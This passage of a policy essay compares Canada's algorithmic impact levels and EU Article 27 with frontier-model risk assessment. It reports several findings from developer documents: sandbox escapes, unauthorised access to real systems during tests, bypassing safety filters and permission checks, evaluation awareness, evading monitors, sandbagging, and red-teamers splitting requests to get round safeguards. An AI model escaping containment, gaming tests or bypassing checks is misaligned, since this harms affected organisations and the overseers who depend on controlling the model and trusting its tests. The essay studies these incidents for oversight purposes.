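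If the company did exclude decisions about residence permits, the immigration office could take on the provider's obligations, as a deployer can when it changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Because its officers changed the order in which they worked, the office could then have to give regulators technical documentation for a product it did not build.

Another part of the classification is more open to dispute. A system in a high-risk area can be exempt from most of the requirements if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people interviewed about the same system sometimes disagreed about its classification.

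Some of them thought a system was not high-risk because an officer could override it. Two people working on software that transcribes and summarises case workers' conversations with benefit applicants thought theirs was high-risk because it would contribute to decisions. Canada's rules are clearer on this question. A summary that an officer sees while making the decision is in scope, whoever has the final say.

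### The deployer's assessment under Article 27

Deployers do their part of the EU arrangement by carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment. *Article 27*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires one from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use high-risk systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

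Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the national authority that supervises the market and updates the information when it changes. A benefits office could answer these questions about its own claimants, but a model developer could not, for the same reason it could not answer Canada's questions about the decision.

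The Article 27 duty has not started, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The developer's duties have therefore come into force well before the deployer's. Until then, a public body can use a model without doing an Article 27 assessment, even when the model's developer has already reported on its systemic risks.

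Article 27 also lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an earlier assessment, including one carried out by the provider. This could avoid much repetition, but someone has to decide which cases are similar. Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, consulted more than 60 companies for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, and found that some use a single assessment for several comparable uses, without a clear rule for deciding which uses are comparable. A housing benefit claimant and an asylum applicant have very different things to lose, even if the offices handling their cases use the same assistant to summarise files.

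The provider's assessment is also an imperfect substitute because it may miss the setting in which people are harmed. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, cited in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), argues that such assessments tend to concentrate on the product instead. He also finds it unclear whether the provider must show the deployer its full assessment. A deployer could therefore rely on an assessment that did not consider the deployer's clients and that the deployer may not have read in full.

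### What deployers cannot find out

When a developer and a deployer divide the work, each depends on the other's information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment (2026)* describes what each party should disclose under the EU Act when an organisation such as a bank builds recruitment software on someone else's model. The model's developer publishes a summary of the training content and gives the bank specified technical information. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, this includes a standard documentation form. The bank gives instructions for use to the human resources department that runs the software, and the department tells applicants what part the system played.

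A rejected applicant may then ask for an explanation, and the department must describe the main elements of the decision. It can only use what the bank passed on, which depends on what the developer told the bank. The parties can agree to share more than the law requires, but a small public body may have little power to demand this from a large supplier.

The Model Report does not fill this gap, because it goes to the AI Office, not to the departments that use the model. A benefits office would want to know more ordinary things, such as how often the model omits facts from badly written letters.

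Companies told Berrick they wanted to know where training data came from, whether it included personal or sensitive information, whether anyone had tested the model for bias, and what its limitations were. Developers sometimes refused to answer for commercial reasons. Sometimes they could not answer, because the training data was too large to examine thoroughly or they could not explain the model's behaviour themselves. In other cases the company was talking to a salesperson who lacked the technical knowledge, or to a software vendor that had never received the information from the developer.

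These were private companies, some with specialist staff, so many public bodies probably do no better. Several companies said suppliers had become more forthcoming, and one suggested pointing to a supplier's legal duties or the risk to its reputation. A bank can make that argument more easily than most customers, because its regulators expect it to question suppliers.

Berrick also reports that companies may look less closely at models from well-known developers. This is an understandable way for one company to save time, but if agencies across a government did the same, they would scrutinize the most widely shared models least, even though faults in those models would affect the most people.

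*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models (2026)* found that, among models whose weights anyone can download, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers documented them. The paper also describes a problem of hidden inheritance. When a developer trains a model partly on the output of another model and does not report this, users cannot tell where the new model's safety behaviour came from or what faults it may have inherited.

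The companies spoke to Berrick in 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Later evidence suggests only a modest improvement. *MÖVE (2026)*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that almost all providers poorly documented their training data, their measures against bias, and their computing and energy use. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored only slightly better overall than the others. Most of their advantage was in matters such as intended use and licensing. These details are useful to a buyer, but a benefits office could not use them to work out whom the model is likely to treat unfairly.

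Even documentation that is complete at purchase may become outdated. *Silent Updates (2026)*, which examines how providers disclose changes to models after release, points out that deployers can act only on information available outside the provider. If the supplier changed the assistant without announcing it, the benefits office could be using a model quite different from the one it assessed.

Developers lack information too. They know how they built a model, but information about what happens in a workplace belongs to the organisations that use it, and often nobody collects it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations (2026)*. Developers also seldom publish what they know about use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* cites a 2024 index in which they scored an average of 15% for transparency about downstream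 impact.

Departments may also fail to record how they shape a model's behaviour through prompts, the written instructions that accompany each request. A model told to list reasons for refusing a claim will produce a different summary from one told to list the evidence on both sides. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons (2026)* argues that documentation about a model covers little of these local choices, and warns that staff can change prompts without leaving a reviewable record. The developer cannot assess instructions it has never seen, so the department has to keep track of them.

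### Whether the comparison holds

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that companies building frontier models can learn much from Canada's questionnaire. Many public bodies use it, some with little expertise in AI, and it mainly concerns treating people fairly. Frontier assessments come from a few companies with deep technical knowledge and strong commercial reasons to release their models, and the harms they consider include mass death. On that view, these companies would learn more from aviation or nuclear power.

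Frontier developers do have more expertise in assessment than the providers and deployers FRA interviewed. FRA based its report on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five EU countries, most of whom spoke before detailed guidance existed. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Those working on education systems did not mention the right to education, and those working on law enforcement did not mention the presumption of innocence. Several wanted templates and training. A frontier developer employs people who design tests for dangerous abilities, and a simplified form would probably make its assessment worse.

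The small number of developers also weakens the case for a points system. A common scale helps a central office that oversees dozens of departments, but a regulator that supervises a few companies can read each report and ask questions about it. Canada's scoring method is therefore one of the least useful parts of its assessment for a frontier regulator to copy.

Frontier regulators also cannot rely as much on correcting mistakes afterwards. If an officer wrongly refuses a benefit, the claimant may be able to appeal, and the department can count successful appeals and change its system. These remedies often come late, but they provide evidence. An appeal cannot undo a catastrophe, and developers need to correct their risk estimates before catastrophes happen. Canada's rule of choosing the lowest option when an answer is unknown would be much more dangerous for frontier AI than in a benefits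 office, where the next few months of claims might reveal the error.

Other lessons depend less on the kind of harm or the skill of the staff. Developers can be expert at building a model without knowing how an immigration officer will use it in a busy week. Better-qualified staff also do not make an organisation neutral about its own project. A department may want to clear a backlog, and a developer may want to release a model before its competitors do. The developer usually has more money at stake, so commercial pressure is a reason to take Canada's difficulties with self-assessment more seriously.

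A department that finds its use of a model acceptable has not shown that the model is safe elsewhere. Likewise, a developer can find no serious risk of catastrophe in a model that treats claimants unfairly. California's catastrophic risk assessments do not cover wrongful refusals. The EU's systemic risk assessments come closer to covering them because they extend to fundamental rights, but a fault that affects a few hundred people across ten departments might not be large enough to count as a systemic risk.

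Both assessments could therefore miss such a fault, because it would be too small for the developer to treat as a systemic risk and too widely spread for any one department to recognise. The EU's requirements for providers of high-risk systems may catch some of these faults from December 2027, but only if the product counts as high-risk and its provider can get enough information about the model. Canada's questionnaire has no equivalent step, because each department reports on its own system.

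Aviation and nuclear power may well offer better methods for estimating rare disasters, but they are less helpful when one product goes to thousands of organisations that each decide what to use it for. Government departments are already among those organisations. To help them, a frontier developer's assessment needs to reach them and cover faults well short of catastrophe. Departments also need a way to tell the developer or a central office when the same fault keeps appearing in their files.

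## How frontier assessments estimate risk when uses are unknown

A frontier developer cannot describe the people its model will affect, so it starts by picking a disaster the model might contribute to. It then works out what someone would have to do to cause that disaster and tests whether the model can help. The assessment focuses on the most dangerous plausible user, regardless of who else uses the model.

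The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, gives the fullest official account of this method. A company that signs the Code must complete the whole process at least once before putting a model on the EU market, although it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

### From a list of risks to a Model Report

The company first identifies the risks. It must always assess four that the Code specifies: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health and the environment.

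Next, the company writes risk scenarios, which trace a path from the model to the harm. In one scenario, criminals with modest skills might try to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom. They would have to get into the network, build an attack that works there, and keep the hospital locked out until it pays. The company can use the scenario to decide which of the model's abilities to test and which matter less. For example, the ability to write ransom notes adds little risk if criminals can already write them.

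The company then tests the model, using methods that include sets of questions, practical tasks, red teaming (in which people try to get harmful results out of the model) and uplift studies (which compare what people achieve with and without it). Testers have to try hard, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and do some open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted.

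To estimate the risk, the company combines the test results with the scenario. Suppose 50 groups attempt the hospital attack each year and, without AI, succeed at the three steps with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. If the steps are independent, each group has a 2% chance of success (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4), so an average of one attack a year succeeds. If a model raises the probability of success at the second step from 10% to 40%, each group's chance rises to 8% and the average rises to four successful attacks a year. If safeguards prevent nine in ten groups from getting that help, 45 groups have a 2% chance and five have an 8% chance, which lowers the average to 1.3.

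A capability test helps to estimate the middle probability, and a test of safeguards helps to estimate how many groups the safeguards would stop. Neither test measures how many groups will try, and more may try if an attack becomes easier. The estimate therefore still depends on how people use the model, although the developer no longer has to describe every use. The Code accepts estimates in words as well as numbers, and the evidence often supports nothing more precise than "low" or "moderate".

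The company compares its estimate with criteria it has already set, leaving a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities or the safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. In its Model Report to the AI Office, the company explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

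The Code's preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet assess completely. Canada takes the opposite approach, telling assessors to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. But the Code's preamble leaves companies plenty of room to decide how much caution is enough.

### What Anthropic tested in Claude Mythos 5.1

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors, which have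 the same arrangement.

Anthropic divides biological and chemical risk into two levels. At the lower level, a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background produce a known weapon. At the higher level, it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

For the lower level, Anthropic ran automated tests with pass marks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the pass mark of 0.80. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did badly on a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, but Anthropic doubts that this test reflects real success and plans to drop it. Anthropic concluded that the model might have reached the lower level and applied that level's safeguards without being sure.

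Uncertainty therefore counted against the model. Other companies have made similar choices. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, says that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons.

The higher level required more judgement. In one automated test, Mythos 5.1 analysed RNA sequences, predicted how well other sequences would perform and designed new ones. A biotechnology company had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. The model scored above the 75th percentile of that group, Anthropic's first mark, in both prediction and design. One of its eight attempts beat the best human score for prediction.

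In another exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Specialists did slightly better than generalists, but graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

Experts who tried to plan attacks with it were less impressed. They rated its help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The experts found that it rarely produced new ideas, understated obstacles until challenged, and made errors that users without the right expertise tended to miss.

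Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic decided that the model did not reach the higher level, even though it did well on the automated tests. The decision seems reasonable, but the experts' findings behind it may be somewhat too reassuring. The experts generally used an earlier version from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards so that refusals would not hide its abilities, and Anthropic suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the released model does. The company acknowledged a modest loss of confidence and gave Mythos 5.1 broader biology safeguards than it gave its weaker models.

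Anthropic relied even more on judgement when it assessed whether the model could automate AI research. It skipped its older automated tests because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. The main evidence came from its staff's daily work with the model. Its output often presented guesses as facts and overstated how much was finished, and it often failed to follow instructions. The model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, but it withheld many of the measurements because it considered them sensitive.

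The blogger Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) disputes the same verdict on the next version. A few days before that review, the research organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. Because the threshold is two times, a small error in the estimate could reverse the conclusion. Mowshowitz agrees with the biology verdict for version 5.2 but asks what higher score would have changed it.

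In a cybersecurity test, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model known crashes in an old version of Firefox. The model turned them into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The test environment lacked some of the browser's normal defences, so an attacker could not expect the same 98% success rate against real users. Anthropic put the model in the lower of its two cyber tiers because it had not seen the model develop novel kinds of attack.

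Assessors turn the safeguards off for capability tests like this one, to find out what the model can do. To test the safeguards themselves, they leave them on and have people or programs try to get around them. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on known software flaws. Its testers never got a complete attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions they succeeded by splitting the job into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for the most dangerous parts.

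Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, in which case Fable added little risk. The result still shows a limit of assessing one model at a time, because a developer cannot test its model in combination with every other model a user might have.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the people being influenced were simulated. When in doubt about biology, the company had applied the safeguards for the level in question. Its summary does not report a comparable decision for manipulation.

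### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Some dangers are especially hard to measure with tests. A model might do well in every test and still pursue aims its developer did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. For such dangers, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use or setting. The main conclusion depends on narrower claims, each supported by evidence, so a critic can challenge the weakest part without disputing the rest.

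Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that their known misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The claim about hidden misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as underestimating how often its models recognise a test.

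When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, it revisited these claims. Mythos 5.1 had done better than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on a test of completing hidden tasks undetected, which weakened the claim about covert ability. Anthropic said it had since improved its monitoring. Mythos Preview had evaded the old monitor in 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new one in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason at length before acting and in 22% when it could not.

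Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker. A critic could reasonably disagree, since one of the two results got worse despite the better monitor, and would have both a specific claim to challenge and the numbers to challenge it with.

The strength of a safety case depends on how completely it identifies the dangers. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that it has considered enough of the ways a model could cause harm, and no test can establish this.

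### How much of this is another checklist?

The Code's four specified risks are a useful checklist. They prevent a company from leaving out a danger because the findings might be awkward, and they let the AI Office examine the same topics at every company. A checklist becomes a problem when a company passes its tests for the four risks and doesn't look for others.

The open-ended search is supposed to prevent this, but it is much harder to enforce. An official can see that a company has left out its cyber tests, but will find it far harder to notice a missing risk that nobody at the company thought of. The severe risks in Anthropic's card closely follow the Code's list: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and models acting against their developer's wishes. The clearest addition is the automation of research.

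Testing can still reveal behavior that nobody listed in advance. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but reported it. A form with fixed answers would probably have had no place to record it.

The larger difference is that Canada's questionnaire turns answers into a result by adding up points, and anyone can check the total. Anthropic has far better evidence about its model, but no outsider can calculate from that evidence whether the model has reached the higher biology level. Automated test scores and expert opinions conflicted, and the company decided which mattered more.

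A formula might not have done better. If Anthropic had tied the higher level to its automated tests, it might have had to treat Mythos 5.1 as a substitute for rare experts even though the experts disagreed. A developer that relies on judgement can discount a test because it is poor or because its result is inconvenient, and readers of the published card may not be able to tell which.

Different companies' verdicts are also hard to compare because each company defines its own risk levels, whereas Canada's impact levels all come from one questionnaire. Two days after Anthropic's card appeared, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, while Anthropic had put Mythos 5.1 in its lower tier. OpenAI requires a model to meet only one of two conditions to count as Critical, and Anthropic describes its higher tier in different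 terms, so the ratings do not show that Astra was the more dangerous model.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Besides skipping its older research tasks, Anthropic retired a cybersecurity test called CyberGym for this reason. The Firefox test is nearly saturated. Tests of safeguards can saturate too. Fable 5.1's filters reached the top score on Anthropic's test of whether they recognise harmful cyber requests, so a later version could not score higher even if it were much better at stopping attackers.

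A saturated capability test still shows that a model has an ability, so it can support a decision to add safeguards. But it is much less useful for showing that the model remains below a higher level of danger. Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its "low" rating for the risk from automated research, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

Developers can write harder tests, but a new test has no scores from earlier models and often no human results for comparison. Each replacement therefore makes it harder to see how quickly a danger is growing. Canada has a milder version of this problem when it revises its questionnaire. Developers replace tests for frontier models much more often, and in the meantime they rely more on expert judgement while the models become more capable.

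### What a focus on catastrophe leaves out

The Code's open-ended search for risks might cover a model that omits facts from some claimants' files, because the Code lists discrimination as an example. But in a statement published with the chapter in the European Commission text, the experts who led the drafting stress that a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An older, weaker model might treat the same claimants just as unfairly, so on this reading a developer could leave the fault out of its assessment.

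Anthropic does test for some harms well short of catastrophe. Its card has sections on child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, election integrity and bias. In one test, researchers sent the model harmful requests in seven languages. The model avoided helping with the harm in 94.67% of cases without product instructions, and in 99.53% with the instructions Anthropic uses on its chat website.

The instructions cut the same model's failure rate from about 5.3% to 0.5%. A government department that builds its own assistant would start without them and have to write its own. Even a careful test of everyday harms therefore measures the model in a particular setting, and a department cannot assume that the lower rate applies to its assistant.

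Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their subject after their first report, in 2025, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and aims to complement other work, including that of a United Nations panel. A review of research can leave a topic to another panel without much loss, but when a developer leaves a harm out of its tests, few outsiders have enough access to the model before release to test for it themselves.

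### Whether test results predict behaviour in use

A developer's assessment is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way after release. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. So dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Canadian officials rarely face this problem, because an ordinary system for sorting benefit claims does not behave differently when someone assesses it.

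Anthropic tries to detect evaluation awareness by examining activity inside the model. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

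The article's main complaint is that Anthropic did not estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The model might behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the assessment too reassuring, or it might treat the test as a game and behave worse than it would with a customer. The 43% figure is a reason to trust the tests less, but it does not show how much less or in which direction to correct their results.

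This also makes improved test results harder to interpret. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was less inclined to break out of its sandbox in controlled tests. Anthropic may well have fixed the problem, but the new model is also the one that most often recognises when it is being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

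Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. These cases point to another problem with test awareness, since a model may act with less restraint if it treats its environment as a simulation.

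The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its tests of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended task that affected real people and organisations. The cyber safeguards were off, so customers should expect a much lower rate. After disclosures about its models' behaviour in cyber tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its original argument probably still held.

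Records of ordinary use are a better guide. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model got around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, usually to finish a task for the user. The chance is low for any single response, but there could still be dozens of cases in every million. Anthropic's staff are also unusual users, and a model may behave differently for people who know less about it.

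A simpler weakness of safeguard tests is that they cannot show whether the safeguards are on. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and the company later downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. In the hospital example, the lower estimate holds only if the safeguards are running wherever the criminals can reach the model.

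### Results that others can repeat

Despite these faults, measurements of ability have an advantage over answers on a form because others can repeat them. If a developer reports 245 successful attacks in 250 attempts, another laboratory with the same model and task can try to reproduce the result. A critic who doubts a department's claim that the effects of its decisions are "likely reversible" may have no way to settle the matter before the system is in use.

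Revising a test and running it again can change the results. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored higher than its Mythos 5 (0.59 to 0.56) on the old version of a test of virology questions with images, but lower (0.55 to 0.59) on the updated version. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and the reversal supports that view. OpenAI (2026) revised some of its alignment tests after releasing GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions to its system card.

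Searching records again can also reveal incidents missed the first time. When Anthropic first looked for tests that had reached the internet, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The company could correct its mistake because it had kept records of what the models did.

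Outsiders can repeat a test only if they can get both the model and the test, and some tests are best kept secret. The RNA test uses unpublished sequences, which gives Anthropic high confidence that the model did not learn the answers in training. Publishing the sequences would let others check the result but would spoil the test for future models. A regulator or trusted evaluator could run the test privately, but the public would then have to trust whoever ran it.

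Refuting a score is also much easier than refuting the verdict based on it. If another laboratory repeated one of the virology tasks and got 0.70 instead of 0.81, Anthropic could keep the same safeguards, since it applies them despite its doubts. Even perfect scores on the automated tests for the higher level might not change the verdict on that level, which depends on the experts' view of the model's judgement. A developer could make its verdicts easier to challenge by deciding before the tests which results would change them. The Code comes close to requiring this, since it calls for a company to describe the conditions under which its reasoning would fail.

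## Matching duties to the level of risk

Each of Canada's impact levels carries its own duties. A department with a Level I system needs no outside review, while one with a Level IV system needs permission from a committee of cabinet ministers. The frontier regimes also reserve their heaviest duties for the riskiest cases, but they don't use a questionnaire to sort cases. The laws sort them by the developer's revenue and how much computation it used, while the companies' own frameworks sort them by what a model can do.

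### What each Canadian level requires

The duties below follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposal for the latest round of amendments, except for the peer review row, which follows the government's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The guide and the proposal use different clause numbers for the Directive, so the final wording of the other duties may differ in places from the proposal.

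| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | A published account of how the system works in general | Also an individual explanation when a client loses a benefit or service or faces regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
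| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | General, suited to each role | As Level I | Technical and recurring | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant Deputy Minister | Assistant Deputy Minister | Deputy Head | Treasury Board |

The Assistant Deputy Minister is the senior official responsible for the program, and the Deputy Head is the department's top official. No level forbids a system outright, but a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which can refuse. At all other levels, the department itself decides whether to go ahead.

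Many duties are the same at every level. According to the Government of Canada, departments must get legal advice before development, test and monitor outcomes, and give clients a way to challenge decisions. Under the 2024 proposal, they must also record complaints and each time staff override the system, and publish information on how well the system works. Clients receive a plain-language notice that an automated system will make or assist the decision. At the higher levels, the notice must also direct them to the published explanation.

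The lower levels would carry more duties under the proposal than they did in the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. In that text, a Level I system needed no notice or staff training, and neither Level I nor Level II systems needed anyone's approval. Employment and Social Development Canada assessed its model for sorting old benefit claims under those rules, and the Level I result lists neither peer review nor notice. Under the proposal, the same model would need a notice, trained staff and a senior official's approval. A department that wrongly placed a system at Level I would therefore escape fewer duties than under the 2023 text.

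The largest change comes between Levels II and III. At Level II, software can refuse someone a benefit without an officer looking at the case first, while at Level III an officer must make the decision. Departments can do more than a system's level requires. PSPC's pay assistant was rated Level II, yet the department's compensation agents still make every decision.

From Level II upwards, a department must tell a client it refuses the main factors behind the system's output, such as the weights in a scoring formula, and how officers used that output. This is easy with a rules-based system but much harder with a large language model, because the explanation the model generates may not reflect how it produced its answer.

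Most of these duties concern the people around a system, such as those who review it, approve it or make the final decision. The frontier duties concern the company and the model, and include filtering dangerous requests, protecting the weights from theft and reporting to a regulator.

### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs, to train it. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have systemic risk duties in the EU but none under the state laws.

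Developers can estimate the figure with simple arithmetic. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a typical language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to learn from the error. Total compute is therefore roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU threshold. Training it on 8 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24, just under it. The formula covers only the first and usually largest stage of training. The California statute also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), so a developer cannot get under its threshold by leaving those stages out of the total.

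The main advantage of compute as a measure is that a developer can work out before training whether it will cross a threshold, because it has to reserve thousands of chips for a large run. The EU and California can therefore apply their rules before the finished model is tested. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU's compute threshold or learning that it will. California's definition of a frontier developer includes one that has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the state's threshold.

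But training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. As training methods and data improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually lets more capable models through. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability using far less compute. A model can improve after training, too, if its users give it better tools or let it reason for longer. The threshold can also catch an inefficiently trained or ageing model that adds nothing to what attackers could already do.

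The EU has ways to correct these mistakes. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold.

California's definition is more rigid. A smaller model does not count as a frontier model even if it scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. Only new legislation can change it, and developers may release new models several times during that process.

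### Revenue

The state laws add a second threshold, based on company revenue. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California, smaller developers do not need a safety framework but must still publish transparency reports.

Revenue is easy to establish from accounts, and the revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of a full compliance programme. But revenue does not measure the risk a model poses. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a model as dangerous as any on the market and remain below the threshold. A retailer or carmaker with large sales could already be above it when it trained its first frontier model.

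The test also relies on the previous year's revenue. Suppose a developer earns $300 million in 2026, releases a very capable model in March 2027 and earns $800 million that year, mostly from that model. The company would become a large developer only in January 2028, so the law would not have required it to have a framework during the ten months in which the model spread most quickly.

This gap may be small in practice, since few companies can pay for 10^26 operations without substantial revenue or a rich parent company, and a parent's revenue counts. But investors have funded AI companies well before those companies had large sales. A legislature could count money raised or spent on computing, as well as revenue, to spare small firms without exempting rich ones.

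### Capability thresholds

The capability thresholds in company frameworks come closer to measuring danger. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose the levels.

Capability is the last measure of risk that a developer learns. The developer can test partly trained versions, but it cannot be sure what the finished model can do until the model exists. By that time, it has paid for the training and may have announced a release date. Customers also sometimes find abilities that the tests missed.

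Learning a model's risk level late is a particular problem for security. If tests show that a model needs strong protection against theft, the company should have had that protection in place before testing began, because someone could have stolen the weights during the tests. The Code partly addresses this by having companies estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. A company that expects to cross a threshold in six months has time to build the safeguards.

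Capability thresholds can also misclassify a model for the reasons that came up with Claude Mythos 5.1: models become too capable for the tests to measure, sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and can do well on automated tests while experts remain unimpressed. Test scores can also overstate capability, since a good score on an artificial task may not carry over to a real laboratory.

The state laws apply the three measures in sequence. Compute determines whether a model is a frontier model, revenue determines whether its developer needs a framework, and the thresholds in that framework determine which safeguards the model gets. Compute and revenue are the least accurate of the three, and their mistakes are the hardest to notice. If a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, nobody has a legal reason to run the test that would reveal the danger.

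### When the evidence does not settle the tier

Canada's lowest-option rule for unknown answers can put a poorly understood system in a lower level. In 2025 two frontier developers did the opposite.

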